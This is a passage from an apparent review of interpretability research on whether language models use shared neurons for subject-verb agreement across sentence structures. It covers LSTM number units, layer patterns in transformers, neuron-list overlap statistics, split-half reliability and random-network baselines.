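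**Signed or absolute scores.** Mueller and colleagues ranked neurons by signed NIE, whereas Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, ranked the connections between a model's components by the absolute value of their scores. With absolute values, a neuron that strongly supports the right verb in one structure and strongly opposes it in another can count as shared. That would be odd evidence for a common encoding. Signed scores exclude such a neuron, but they miss any neuron that opposes the right verb in every structure. Reporting supporting and opposing effects separately would show both the neurons that consistently support the right verb and those that consistently oppose it.

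Antverg and Belinkov compared three ways of ranking neurons by how informative they are about a grammatical property. The simplest, which uses differences between average activations, produced the most consistent lists across languages. A method based on a probabilistic classifier rarely produced consistent lists, even with the same model and layer. A low overlap can therefore result from either an unstable ranking or a real difference between languages or structures.

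**Many comparisons.** Six structures form 15 pairs. If no pair shared neurons and the tests were independent, each with a 5% false-positive rate, there would be a 54% chance of at least one false positive. Kryvosheieva and colleagues compared 67 grammatical patterns, which form 2,211 pairs, enough for about 110 false positives at the same rate. In *Same Neurons, Different Languages*, Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues (2022) compared lists of 50 neurons across many pairs of languages and used the Holm–Bonferroni correction to address this problem. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on until a test fails. With 15 pairs, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.0033. If each structure has a list of 30 neurons drawn from 9,984, two shared neurons would narrowly miss this threshold and three would pass.

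To test whether similar structures share more neurons than dissimilar ones, Finlayson and colleagues calculated an expected similarity for each pair of structures from features such as the distance between subject and verb and the presence of an attractor. For each model, they displayed the layer with the smallest sum of absolute differences between the expected similarities and the observed overlaps. For GPT-2 Medium, this was layer 21 of 24.

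The best of 24 layers will fit a hypothesis better than a typical layer even if the layers differ only by noise. Finlayson and colleagues reported every layer for DistilGPT-2, the smallest model they tested. The total was 510 in the best layer, between 565 and 677 in the five layers before it, and 1,301 in the last. The chosen layer was only moderately better than most of the others, so the pattern does not depend entirely on the choice. They also gave more weight to the distance between subject and verb after their first version made some structures look more alike than they thought people would judge them. Such adjustments are safest when made before anyone has seen the overlaps.

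Lin and colleagues chose the length of their neuron lists to maximise the overlap, which would bias the result upwards if they measured it on the same data. They avoided this by choosing the length on 20% of the data, then selecting the neurons again and measuring the overlap on the rest.

### How well does a structure match itself?

Even an overlap of 40% is hard to interpret without knowing how high it could have been. A neuron's score is an average over a limited number of prompts, so a different set of prompts would give a somewhat different list of neurons for the same structure. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, argue that researchers should treat such scores as statistical estimates and routinely report how stable they are. They calculated exact causal effects in GPT-2 Small on a task that involves identifying the indirect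 object of a sentence, and found that the effect of the same connection varied widely between inputs.

Split-half overlap measures this stability. The researcher randomly divides the prompts for one structure into two halves, makes a list from each half, and calculates the overlap between the lists. We shouldn't expect two different structures to match better than a structure matches itself. An overlap of 40% between structures is therefore almost as high as the method could show if the split-half overlap is 45%, but means that the structures differ substantially if it is 90%. In the examples with 100 and 5,000 agreement neurons, split-half overlap would also be about 14% or 15%, so we would know that the lists were unreliable and the structures were not really different.

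This ceiling applies only if all the lists come from the same number of prompts. Kryvosheieva and colleagues calculated split-half overlap from 500 sentence pairs in each half, but used all 1,000 pairs to compare different grammatical patterns. Lists from more data are usually more reliable, so their split-half figures probably understate how well the full lists could match. The effect was obvious for one set of 40 agreement pairs, where each half had only 20. Lists from this set overlapped more with lists from BLiMP, their much larger main benchmark, than lists from its two halves overlapped with each other. Researchers can make the comparison fair by using only half of the prompts for each structure when they compare structures.

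Méloux and colleagues used a related method, the bootstrap. They created 100 new datasets by drawing examples at random from the original, allowing repeats, and compared the results using IoU. This works well for finding unstable results, but it makes a poor ceiling for overlap because all the new datasets share the chance patterns of the original. Their lists of neurons would overlap more than chance even if no neuron had any real effect. Two halves with no sentences in common avoid this problem, though they may still share nouns and verbs. A stricter version would give each half its own vocabulary.

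Wu and colleagues studied subject-verb agreement by drawing four separate samples of 1,000 sentences and comparing the resulting sets of connections within each sentence template. This showed how much of the variation came from sampling, which comparing different templates alone could not have done. They also compared the sets found for individual sentences from different templates. In GPT-2 Small, the templates fell into two groups, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them.

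### A recipe for reporting overlap

1. State which activations count as neurons, how many there are, how the score works, and whether the ranking uses signed or absolute values.
2. Fix the cut-off and the layers in advance, or choose them on separate data, and show the results for at least one smaller and one larger cut-off.
3. Give the number of shared neurons as well as the percentage, and say whether the percentage is overlap or IoU.
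4. Put the chance overlap next to it on the same scale, preferably from random lists with the same number of neurons in each layer, and correct the p-values for the number of pairs.
5. Include the overlap with a task that uses similar words but does not require agreement.
6. Report the split-half overlap for both structures, using as many prompts per list as in the main comparison.

For an invented study of multilingual BERT, two sentences could report the overlap and its baselines: "Of the top 30 neurons for each structure, ranked by signed NIE from a total of 9,984, the two structures shared 12 (40%), with 100 prompts per list. Random lists matched by layer shared 0.3 neurons on average, the lists for agreement and for common word pairs shared 1, and lists from two halves of the same structure's prompts shared 18."

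## Do different sentence structures use the same neurons?

Between 2019 and 2022, researchers found that some neurons matter for agreement in several sentence structures and others in only a few. The biggest difference was usually between sentences where the verb directly follows its subject and sentences where other words separate them. The networks were small by today's standards, but later experiments have reused many of the sentences and methods from these studies.

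### Two units that carry number over a distance

The first detailed evidence came from an LSTM, which reads one word at a time and stores information from earlier words in a fixed set of units. After "the boys near the car", those units must still encode that "boys" is plural, because the network can't look back at the word. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) studied an LSTM with two layers of 650 units each, trained on Wikipedia text by Gulordava and colleagues. They set each of the 1,300 units to zero in turn and measured how often the network still gave the right verb form the higher probability. They used seven sentence structures, with 600 sentences for each combination of singular and plural nouns.

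Two units in the second layer stood out. Unit 776 mattered only for plural subjects, and unit 988 only for singular ones. In the table, "little change" means accuracy fell by less than 10 percentage points.

| Sentence opening | Full network | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boys | 100% | Little change | Little change |
| The boys openly and deliberately | 99.3% | 79.2% | Little change |
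| The boy openly and deliberately | 98.7% | Little change | 82.0% |
| The boys near the car | 92.0% | 48.0% | Little change |
| The boy near the cars | 87.2% | Little change | 54.2% |
| The boys near the car kindly | 99.2% | 63.7% | Little change |
| The boy near the cars kindly | 91.2% | Little change | 54.0% |

No other unit consistently brought accuracy down to around chance when a noun of the other number came between subject and verb. Nobody counted overlap in this experiment, but the table shows that the network relies on the same two units whether or not an adverb follows the prepositional phrase, so these structures share units. The network also relies on them to some extent when there is no intervening noun and only "openly and deliberately" separates the subject from the verb.

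The network got "the boys greet" right without either unit because other units also carry number, though only briefly. Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear classifier to read the subject's number from the rest of the network when the subject appeared, then applied it at later words. In sentences like "the boys near the car", it worked for a few words. Around "car", it began to predict the opposite number, because these units had switched to the number of the latest noun. They found ten of these short-range units in the second layer. Setting all ten to zero reduced accuracy on the easy sentences significantly more than doing the same to random groups of ten.

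The LSTM's short-range units track the grammatical number of the most recent noun, a shortcut that gives the right answer when no other noun comes between the subject and the verb. The two long-range units store the number of the actual subject. Lakretz and colleagues noticed that the long-range units were almost always right even when the network chose the wrong verb, and suggested that the short-range units might be interfering.

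### How the long-range units hold on to the subject

An LSTM unit's memory at word t is

C(t) = f × C(t − 1) + i × new value,

where f and i are "gates", numbers between 0 and 1 that the network recalculates at every word. If f is 1 and i is 0, the memory stays as it was. A unit can therefore protect the subject's number by opening i at the subject and then keeping i near 0 and f near 1 until the verb. Units 776 and 988 roughly follow this pattern.

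The gates of both number units depend heavily on a third unit, 1150. Its activity rises between the subject and its verb and drops right afterwards, and its connections to the number units push f towards 1 and i towards 0. Lakretz and colleagues observed the same rise and fall when the subject and verb were separated by adverbs, a prepositional phrase, a relative clause, or two nouns and two verbs. This is good evidence that the long-range mechanism tracks the relation between subject and verb and doesn't depend on one kind of intervening phrase. They found the unit without using agreement, by looking for activity that predicted how deeply a word was embedded in the sentence.

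In *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020 preprint, published in *Cognition* in 2021), Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues repeated the search in Italian. They used the Italian LSTM of Gulordava and colleagues and trained 19 more that differed only in their random starting weights. In each network, they ablated each unit alone, ranked the units by how much accuracy fell, and then ablated the top one, top two, top three and so on. For a plural subject followed by a singular attractor, average accuracy fell to chance after two units were ablated, and each of the 20 networks reached chance after at most three. As more units were ablated, average accuracy fell to around 10%, because the networks now chose the singular in most cases.

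Nineteen of the 20 networks had a unit that stored grammatical number in the same way as the English units did. In seven of them, a single unit handled both singular and plural, with positive values for one and negative values for the other. Gender agreement between a subject and an adjective, as in "il bambino accanto alla madre è bello" ("the boy near the mother is pretty"), also depended on about three units. The few long-range units therefore weren't specific to one training run or one language.

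Having so few long-range units should cause trouble when a sentence contains two long-distance relations. In "the son that the girl next to the fathers loves avoids", "son" goes with the outer verb, "avoids", and "girl" with the inner verb, "loves". If the long-range unit is already holding the number of "son", it can't also hold the number of "girl" past "fathers". When the two subjects differed in number, the Italian networks chose the wrong form of the inner verb more often than the right one, but they remained better than chance on the outer verb. They did better on the inner verb when it came directly after its subject, as in "the son that the boy observes avoids", where the short-range units could help. Italian speakers tested on similar sentences also made more errors on the inner verb, although they stayed above chance.

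I find this more convincing than the ablations alone, because Lakretz and colleagues used the small number of long-range units to predict a specific failure and then observed it in the intact network.

### Two layer patterns in transformers

In a transformer, an attention head at the position before the verb can retrieve information directly from the subject, so a unit that stores the subject's number from word to word is less necessary. Finlayson and colleagues tested whether transformers nevertheless treat subjects next to the verb differently from subjects separated from it. They took the templates and vocabulary for their six structures from Lakretz and colleagues and added more words and relative clauses. They studied five sizes of GPT-2 and two other models from 2019, Transformer-XL and XLNet. Transformer-XL reads from left to right like GPT-2 but can use a longer stretch of earlier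 text, while XLNet learns to predict the words of a text in many different orders.

For every layer, they averaged the NIEs of the top 5% of neurons. In GPT-2, this produced two distinct patterns:

- When the verb came directly after the subject, in simple agreement or inside a relative clause, the effects kept growing towards the last layers.
- When anything came between them, the effects peaked at the bottom of the network and again in the upper-middle layers, and then fell to zero at the top.

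One adverb was enough to produce the second pattern, and leaving out the word "that" in relative clauses made little difference. In larger versions of GPT-2, the effects were smaller and spread over more layers, but the patterns kept the same shapes. Transformer-XL showed the same division. Finlayson and colleagues concluded that both models have two mechanisms for agreement, one active only when subject and verb are adjacent. In GPT-2 with random weights, the effects were close to zero above the bottom layer.

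Part of this could be due to where the neurons were changed. If each neuron was changed at the subject's position, a change in the last layer could affect the verb only when the subject comes directly before it, as explained earlier. The effect in that layer would then be zero whenever any word comes between them, whether the model has one mechanism for agreement or two. Effects would also be smaller in the layers just below if attention had already copied the subject's number to the position just before the verb.

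Results from BERT suggest that this explanation is incomplete. BERT predicts the verb at the position of a masked word, so the subject is never at the position of the prediction, even in simple agreement. Mueller and colleagues still found two patterns across layers in English BERT, in similar models for French, German, Dutch and Finnish, and in multilingual BERT and XGLM. Again, the pattern depended on whether other words separated the subject from the verb.

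Mueller and colleagues mention two possible reasons for the patterns. The model might encode agreement in one way but use the information differently depending on the words before the verb, or it might have two separate mechanisms. Their results don't distinguish between these possibilities. A layer pattern shows only how much effect the neurons in each layer have, so finding out whether different structures use the same neurons requires comparing the lists of neurons for each structure.

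### Do similar structures share more neurons?

Finlayson and colleagues compared the overlap between each pair of structures with an expected similarity, which they calculated from seven features:

- whether anything separates the subject from the verb
- how many words do so
- whether there is an adverb
- whether there is an attractor
- whether the attractor is singular or plural
- whether there is a relative clause
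- whether there is a prepositional phrase.

Each mismatch adds 1 to the difference between two structures, except that the number of words adds between 0 and 2. The expected similarity is

100 × (largest difference − difference) / largest difference,

where the largest difference is the one between the two least similar structures. If the longest gap, the four words of "that the parents love", counts as 2, then each word adds 0.5. Simple agreement and agreement across one adverb differ by 1 + 0.5 + 1 = 2.5. The largest difference is 6.5, between agreement inside a relative clause and agreement across two adverbs. The first pair therefore gets a similarity of 100 × 4/6.5, or about 62. Simple agreement and agreement across a prepositional phrase get about 15.

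For each model, Finlayson and colleagues showed the layer that fitted best. The table gives the total absolute difference between expected similarity and measured overlap in that layer:

| Model | Layer shown | Total difference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 21 of 24 | 443 |
| Transformer-XL | 15 of 18 | 510 |
| XLNet | 8 of 12 | 486 |

They counted singular and plural attractors separately, which turns the six structures into nine conditions and gives 36 pairs. GPT-2's total of 443 is an average gap of about 12 points per pair. If overlap had nothing to do with structure, so that every pair in a layer had the same overlap, the layer's total could be no lower than about 720, using the expected similarities calculated above. All three models did much better than that. Choosing the best layer makes the results look better, as explained earlier, but it's unlikely to account for such a large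 difference.

I think the evidence that similar structures share more neurons is reasonably good, at least for GPT-2. But some of the agreement with the hypothesis is easy to get. Three of the 36 pairs are the same structure with a singular or a plural attractor, such as "the mother behind the car" and "the mother behind the cars". Any method that picks out neurons reliably should find a high overlap for these three pairs, which have by far the highest expected similarity, along with the pair of adverb structures.

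The total difference is also a poor way to compare the models. Transformer-XL scored worse than XLNet, yet Finlayson and colleagues describe Transformer-XL's overlaps as similar to GPT-2's, and XLNet's as noisier. Transformer-XL's structures shared more neurons in general, and the total counts this extra overlap against it even if the more similar structures still share the most. A rank correlation would avoid this because it uses only the order of the pairs by overlap.

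Transformer-XL also departed from the expected order in two ways. Its neurons for agreement across a relative clause with a singular attractor overlapped more with those for agreement across a prepositional phrase than with those for the same relative clause with a plural attractor. Finlayson and colleagues took this to mean that the attractor's number affected the model more than the kind of phrase containing it. They had also expected agreement inside a relative clause to share more neurons with the attractor structures than simple agreement did, but they found the opposite.

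Overlap also varied with depth. In DistilGPT-2, it tended to rise up to the upper-middle layers, then dropped to almost nothing in the last layer. Transformer-XL and the other versions of GPT-2 showed roughly the same pattern. The percentage of neurons that two structures share therefore applies only to a particular layer, unless the researcher ranks the neurons of the whole model together.

### The XLNet puzzle

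In XLNet, the effects followed a similar course across the layers in all the structures, rather than showing two patterns, and approached zero in the last layer even for simple agreement. Finlayson and colleagues suggested that learning to predict words in many orders had prevented XLNet from developing separate mechanisms for near and distant subjects. But its structures shared fewer high-effect neurons than those in the other models, and pairs of structures shared somewhat more when both had an attractor between subject and verb. If XLNet had one mechanism for every structure, we would expect all pairs to share most of these neurons, and to about the same extent.

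These results don't contradict each other, because a layer pattern doesn't identify individual neurons. Suppose a layer has 768 neurons, and neurons 1 to 38 have an average NIE of 2 for simple agreement, while neurons 101 to 138 have an average NIE of 2 for agreement across a relative clause. The two structures would look identical on a graph of effects by layer but share none of their top 5% of neurons. Two structures could also use the same neurons in every layer but have different layer patterns, if one relies more on the early layers and the other on the late layers.

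XLNet's single pattern might also be partly due to position. The model predicts a word from a separate placeholder, so a change at the subject in the last layer would not affect the verb, even if the two were adjacent. Its low overlap might come from unreliable rankings. Finlayson and colleagues did not report split-half overlap, which would have shown whether the rankings were reliable. So we can't conclude much about XLNet's mechanisms from either finding.

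### Overlap in multilingual models

Mueller and colleagues ranked all the neurons of a model together and kept the top 30 for each structure, without any hypothesis about which structures should be similar. They tested simple agreement, agreement across a prepositional phrase and agreement across a relative clause, using up to 200 sentences for each. In English, both multilingual BERT and XGLM had relatively high overlap between the structures, though the amount varied between pairs of structures.

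They then checked whether the shared neurons were just those that help predict any word from the one before it. The first test used common word pairs, such as "coaxial cable" and "police officer". They measured how much more likely "officer" was than "cable" after "coaxial", and how this changed when "police" replaced "coaxial". They ranked neurons by their contribution to that change, as they had for agreement. The second test used typical descriptions, with the model predicting a noun from an adjective in the short-range version ("red apple") and an adjective from a noun in the long-range version ("the apple is red"). The resulting lists shared no neurons, or almost none, with any of the agreement lists.

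This rules out the possibility that the same few neurons dominate every list, whatever the task. We learn less from it about what the neurons contribute to agreement. The control tasks don't change the number of a noun or the form of a verb, so a neuron that simply makes plural verb forms more likely would also be missing from their lists.

Mueller and colleagues report that the overlap between structures is statistically significant, but with lists of only 30 neurons, very little overlap is needed for significance. In multilingual BERT, two lists reach the usual 5% threshold if they share two neurons. In XGLM, which has more neurons, one shared neuron is enough, because two random lists have only about a 3.5% chance of sharing any. Their description of the overlap as relatively high therefore matters more than its statistical significance.

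The summary of the results also describes two distinct sets of neurons, one for when the subject and verb are adjacent and one for when other words separate them. The sets can't be completely distinct, because there is overlap between all the structures. Simple agreement appears to have many neurons of its own and to share some with the other structures.

### How much of the overlap comes from the words?

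Mueller and colleagues could use only nouns and verbs that the model treats as single tokens, which left very few of the original sentences for some structures. They therefore made a second set with shorter and more common words, such as "cats" instead of "managers" and "see" instead of "observe". The second set also let them test whether the high-effect neurons depend on particular words. If they don't, the top 30 neurons for a structure should be about the same with either set.

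The effects by layer hardly changed, except in one layer of the French model, but the lists of neurons changed more. Lists from the original and the shorter words still shared more neurons than expected by chance, especially in XGLM, but somewhat fewer than lists made with only one set of words. Mueller and colleagues say the overlap for the same structure should ideally have been nearly 100%. They acknowledge that features of the words, rather than grammar, may account for a notable proportion of the overlap they found between structures. They also raise the possibility that the same neurons respond to both words and grammar.

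That ideal is too strict, since two samples of sentences rarely give the same top 30 even when they use the same vocabulary. Some structures had few usable sentences with the original words, so their rankings are probably noisy. Without a split-half overlap for each set of words, we can't tell how much of the shortfall comes from the words and how much from the small samples. The test shows that the models use some of the same neurons for agreement with quite different nouns and verbs, but I would expect the overlap between structures to fall if each had its own vocabulary.

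### Thirty neurons out of how many?

The lists of 30 contain only a small part of the neurons that favour the right verb. Thirty neurons are 0.3% of multilingual BERT's neurons and 0.12% of XGLM's. Mueller and colleagues changed the highest-ranked neurons together in growing groups. For simple agreement in English, the combined effect was largest when the group contained 5.8% of the neurons in BERT, 8.7% in multilingual BERT, 16.5% in XGLM and 25% in GPT-2 Medium. Even the smallest group they changed had more than 30 neurons, so we don't know how much of the effect the listed neurons produce on their own.

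For agreement across a singular relative clause in XGLM, by contrast, almost every additional group of neurons increased the combined effect, all the way through the model. Mueller and colleagues concluded that agreement over a distance involves most of XGLM's neurons, while agreement with an adjacent subject involves a smaller set. Finlayson and colleagues had tentatively suggested the opposite for GPT-2, because the highest individual NIEs were lower when something separated subject and verb. But we would also expect lower individual effects if the overall effect were spread across many neurons, and changing neurons together tests this more directly.

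If long-distance agreement is so widely distributed, the top 30 neurons for a relative clause could be a fairly arbitrary selection from thousands with similar effects, which would lower their overlap with the top neurons for every other structure. The relatively high overlap that Mueller and colleagues found suggests that some neurons stand out in several structures. We can't tell from this overlap whether the thousands of weaker neurons also affect agreement in several structures.

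In multilingual BERT, other neurons cancel out most of what the best neurons contribute to simple agreement. The neurons shared across sentence structures therefore show what part of the model could do for agreement, but they are weaker evidence of how the whole model chooses a verb.

### The same structures in other languages

Mueller and colleagues also compared the top 30 neurons between languages, using translations of the English sentences. In XGLM, English and French shared significantly more neurons than expected by chance for every pair of structures. In multilingual BERT, most pairs showed no significant overlap, except those between agreement across a prepositional phrase and other kinds of long-distance agreement. English shared the most neurons with French, which has similar vocabulary and the same usual word order. In both models, two languages shared far fewer neurons than two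 structures in the same language did.

In XGLM, English and French shared no more neurons when both lists came from the same sentence structure than when they came from different structures. They should have shared more if the model had neurons dedicated to one structure in any language, such as agreement across a relative clause. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the shared neurons may be general agreement neurons, not specific to any structure or language. This fits the results, but the overlap is so low that a small preference for matching structures would be hard to detect with 30 neurons per list.

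Part of the difference between the two models comes from their significance thresholds, since a single shared neuron can be significant in XGLM but not in multilingual BERT. But XGLM also had more overlap in absolute terms. The weak result for multilingual BERT also depends on the method, as *Data-driven Cross-lingual Syntax* (2023) reports significant overlap in the same model across five languages.

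### Is there one mechanism for agreement, or two?

The evidence for specialised neurons is strongest in the LSTMs. Removing one or two units ruins agreement past an attractor but barely affects adjacent agreement, while removing the short-range units harms agreement in the easy sentences. None of the transformer experiments shows such a clear separation. They find effects in different layers and different lists of neurons across sentence structures, but both differences could partly result from where researchers changed the neurons and how many prompts they used.

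Whether short- or long-distance agreement uses more neurons also seems to depend on the architecture. The LSTM stores grammatical number in one or two units over long distances and in a larger group over short distances, while XGLM uses more neurons for long-distance agreement. One likely reason is that an LSTM has to keep the subject's number intact through every word between the subject and verb, which a few dedicated units can do well. A transformer can leave the number at the subject's position and retrieve it when needed.

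The evidence for shared neurons is strongest for structures in which words separate the subject from the verb. The same LSTM units carry the subject's number across prepositional phrases and relative clauses, and in GPT-2 these structures share more neurons with each other than with simple agreement. Low overlap with simple agreement is not necessarily evidence against a general rule. If a transformer has something like the LSTM's short-range units, the neurons identified for simple agreement would include some that track only the nearest noun, even if the model also has a mechanism that identifies the subject in every structure.

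Overlap between lists of neurons can't distinguish between these possibilities, because it doesn't show whether the neurons that matter in one structure are enough to control the verb in another. Yao and colleagues tested this more directly in 2026. They found the parts of pythia-1b that handle agreement across a prepositional phrase, then tested them on simple sentences and two kinds of relative clause.

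## What does a randomly initialised network rule out?

Two lists of neurons can overlap for reasons unrelated to what a model has learned, such as shared vocabulary. These reasons also apply to a randomly initialised network, which has the same architecture and tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens). Researchers can run the same prompts through it and analyse it in the same way. Only the weights differ, because they are random, as they are at the start of training.

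If the random network's lists overlap as much as the trained model's, we don't need training to explain the overlap. If they overlap much less, the difference comes from something the model learned. That could be an abstract rule of agreement, but it could also be matching the verb to the nearest noun, or making plural verbs more likely after certain words. A random network has learned none of these, so comparing it with the trained model can't show which of them explains the difference.

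### The controls in the two agreement studies

Finlayson and colleagues used GPT-2 with random weights as a control in two experiments. Its total effects were always near zero, whereas those of the trained models reached at least 1,000 when the verb directly followed the subject. This is unsurprising because in an untrained network "athlete" and "athletes" are unrelated random vectors, and neither is connected to "confuses" or "confuse". The researchers also measured the natural indirect effects (NIEs) of the random network's individual neurons. In every structure, these effects peaked at layer 0, at values perhaps too small to be meaningful, and stayed close to zero in the higher layers. Finlayson and colleagues concluded that the vast majority of the indirect effect in the trained models comes from learning rather than the architecture.

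This is good evidence about the size of the effects, but Finlayson and colleagues did not report overlap for the random network. The top 5% of a layer with 1,024 neurons is always 51 neurons, whether the largest NIE is 50 or 0.0001. Two lists could therefore match closely even if every neuron on them has a negligible effect.

Mueller and colleagues did measure overlap in a random network. They report near-zero overlap for simple agreement in a randomly initialised multilingual BERT, without giving a figure, and conclude that the overlap between structures in both multilingual BERT and XGLM is unlikely to be due to chance. They don't state how many sets of random weights they tried or which lists they compared. What the result means depends on the comparison:

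- If they compared the random network with the trained one, or with a second random network, low overlap was almost guaranteed. The numbering of neurons in a random network is arbitrary, so neuron 17 has no more in common with neuron 17 in another network than with neuron 400.
- If they compared two samples of simple-agreement prompts in the same random network, low overlap means that its rankings are unstable. Such a network couldn't show much overlap between structures either.
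- If they compared simple agreement with other structures in the same random network, low overlap suggests that the architecture and the prompts don't produce shared neurons on their own.

Only a comparison between structures within one random network would directly support their conclusion.

The result for a random BERT may not extend to a random XGLM, because BERT predicts the verb at a masked word, while XGLM processes text from left to right and, in simple agreement, predicts the verb at the subject itself. Mueller and colleagues do not report results for a random XGLM. Under the hypergeometric formula, two lists are already very unlikely to share several neurons by chance. We need the random network to detect the similarities that the formula does not account for.

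### How an untrained network could share neurons

An untrained network's overlap could exceed the level that the hypergeometric formula predicts. The argument below is a derivation, and neither Finlayson and colleagues nor Mueller and colleagues report testing it.

Let Δz be the change in a neuron's activation when the subject's number changes, and let g be the gradient of log y with respect to that activation, where y is the ratio of the wrong verb form's probability to the right one's. Giving the neuron its new value changes log y by about Δz × g. When this change is small,

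NIE ≈ Δz × g.

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 0.3 after "the farmer" and 0.8 after "the farmers", and the gradient of log y with respect to that activation is 0.2. Then log y rises by 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, which makes y about 10.5% larger, so the NIE is about 0.105. The approximation improves as the effects get smaller, so it should work especially well for random networks.

A neuron ranks high when both factors are large and have the same sign. Either factor can be similar across two sentence structures for reasons unrelated to learning.

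GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so its activations at "farmer" depend only on "the farmer" and are identical in "the farmer confuses", "the farmer gently confuses" and "the farmer behind the cars confuses". If the researcher changes neurons at the subject's position, Δz is therefore the same in all three structures, in every layer and with any weights. In BERT, later words also affect the activations at the subject, so Δz would be similar but not identical.

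The gradient can also be the same across structures. The log of y is the difference between the model's output scores for the two verb forms:

log y = (w_wrong − w_right) · h,

where h is the final vector at the position where the model predicts the verb, and w_wrong and w_right are the output weights for the two forms. For a neuron in the last layer at that position, g is roughly its coordinate of w_wrong − w_right, multiplied by a factor common to the whole layer. It depends on the verb and hardly at all on the words before it. In lower layers, g also depends on how the network carries information to that position. An untrained network's attention heads usually spread their attention fairly evenly over the words, which would make even these gradients somewhat similar across structures.

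One shared factor is enough to raise the overlap. Suppose that Δz is the same in two structures, that the gradients are unrelated, and that all these values are normally distributed. The top 5% of neurons in the two structures would then overlap by about 15% instead of 5%, because a neuron whose activation changes a lot is more likely to have a large effect in both. Two lists of 30 out of 9,984 neurons would share about 1.2 neurons on average instead of 0.09. About a third of the time, they would share at least two, which is enough for significance under the hypergeometric formula. If the gradients were similar too, the overlap would be higher.

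Averaging over many prompts doesn't remove the problem if both structures use the same words. In an untrained network, plural nouns share nothing that singular nouns lack, so a neuron's average Δz depends on the particular nouns in the prompts. The same nouns give the same average in both structures. If each structure had its own nouns and verbs, the averages would be unrelated, and the overlap should fall to the level expected from random lists with the same number of neurons in each layer. Researchers could test this by running the same random network on prompts with shared vocabulary and then on prompts with separate vocabulary.

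The trained GPT-2 has the same property. It processes each word using only that word and the ones before it, so its encoding of the subject's number at "the farmer" has to be the same whether an adverb or a relative clause follows. This accounts for some of the overlap at the subject's position. To estimate how much, a researcher could keep each neuron's Δz from the trained model, shuffle the gradients among the neurons within each layer, and recalculate the overlap.

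A commenter on the LessWrong post *do we need sparsity afterall* expects that ranking neurons by activation change times gradient would find a small set with a large effect even if the neurons were random.

### When all the effects are close to zero

A random network may show almost no overlap between structures either because its architecture doesn't lead different structures to use the same neurons, or because its rankings are so unstable that no two lists of top neurons would match. Its neurons have tiny effects and it has no general representation of plural nouns, so a few words can determine which neurons rank highest.

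The random network's split-half overlap would distinguish between these cases. Suppose the trained model has an overlap of 40% between structures and the random network has 1%. If the neurons selected using two halves of the same structure's prompts also overlap by only 1% in the random network, that network could hardly have shown more overlap between structures, and the comparison adds little to the hypergeometric formula. If they overlap by 50%, the random network has stable rankings but still uses different neurons for different structures. That would be much better evidence that the architecture and the shared words don't explain the trained model's 40%.

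Chance overlap also depends on which layers the top-ranked neurons come from. If the effects peak in the bottom layer, as in the random GPT-2, a ranking of the whole network may take most of its neurons from that layer. The random network's chance overlap would then be higher than the trained model's. Two random lists of 30 neurons from a single layer of 768, for example, would share about 1.2 neurons on average. Each network therefore needs to be compared with its own random lists, which have the same number of neurons from each layer as its real lists.

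Comparison with a random network can also make the trained model's overlap look more meaningful than it is. Trained models may have neurons that appear on every list whatever the task, such as those with massive activations. A random network lacks these neurons, so its overlap would be low even if they accounted for most of the trained model's overlap. To detect them, researchers have to keep the trained weights and change the task or the labels.

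### Comparing five baselines

No single baseline excludes every alternative explanation, because each keeps some properties of the original analysis and removes others.

| Baseline | What stays the same | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analytic chance | The number of neurons and the length of the lists | A lucky draw from equally likely neurons | Effects of the architecture, the words and anything the model learned |
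| Random weights | Architecture, tokeniser, prompts and scoring | Overlap that arises without training | Whether the model learned a rule, a shortcut or neurons that affect every task |
| Shuffled labels | The trained model and its activations, including outliers | Neurons that the method selects whatever the labels | Neurons that respond to a real difference other than agreement |
| Lexical substitutions | The trained model, the structures and the agreement rule | Neurons tied to particular nouns and verbs | Shortcuts that work with any words, such as matching the nearest noun |
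| Early training checkpoints | Architecture, prompts and whatever the model learned up to that point | Overlap that arises before the model has learned agreement | Other things the model learned later, alongside agreement |

To shuffle the labels for NIEs, one could randomly choose which verb form counts as correct for each prompt. A neuron that consistently favours correct agreement would then have positive scores on some prompts and negative scores on others, so its average should be much lower. A few neurons with extreme effects might still make the list, and the overlap between lists produced this way would show how much of the original overlap such neurons could explain.

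An early checkpoint is a stricter baseline than random weights if the model has already learned something relevant. Michaelov and Arnett's models, for example, went through a stage of apparently matching the verb to the preceding noun. If the lists already overlap strongly at that stage, we can't attribute the overlap to a general agreement rule. Changing the words in the sentences wouldn't reveal this problem, because a model can match the verb to the preceding noun with any vocabulary.

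These baselines can also be combined by using a separate vocabulary for each structure and measuring the overlap in both a random network and a trained model. The random network's overlap then shows what the architecture contributes without shared words. If that overlap falls to chance while the trained model's remains high, neither the architecture nor shared words are a good explanation for the trained model's overlap.

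### How many random networks are enough?

One set of random weights gives one overlap, which could be unusually high or low. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes analysing many random networks and calculating a p-value from their results:

p = (1 + number of random networks that do at least as well as the trained one) / (B + 1),

where B is the number of random networks. With one random network, p can't be lower than 1/2, however large the difference. With 20, the lowest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048, and with 100 it is about 0.0099.

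For agreement, the natural quantity to compare is the overlap between two structures' neuron lists within the same network. Suppose the two lists share 12 of 30 neurons in the trained model and no more than five in any of 100 random networks. Then p is 1/101. The p-value would be the same if one random network had shared 11, so a report should also give the distribution, for example a median of one shared neuron and a range from zero to five.

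Comparing all 15 pairs of six structures requires more random networks. Under the Holm–Bonferroni correction, the smallest p-value must be no higher than 0.0033, which takes about 300 random networks. Recording only the highest overlap among the 15 pairs in each random network reduces the number needed. If the trained model's overlap for a pair exceeds the highest overlap in each of 20 random networks, its p-value is 0.048, which already accounts for the 15 comparisons.

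Measuring every NIE directly in 20 random networks would take 20 times as many runs as in one model. Estimating the NIEs from gradients makes the comparison practical. The estimates should also be more accurate in the random networks than in the trained one, because effects in a random network are tiny. The researcher should still use the same score for the random and trained networks, so that any difference comes from the weights, not the method.

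### Probes on untrained networks

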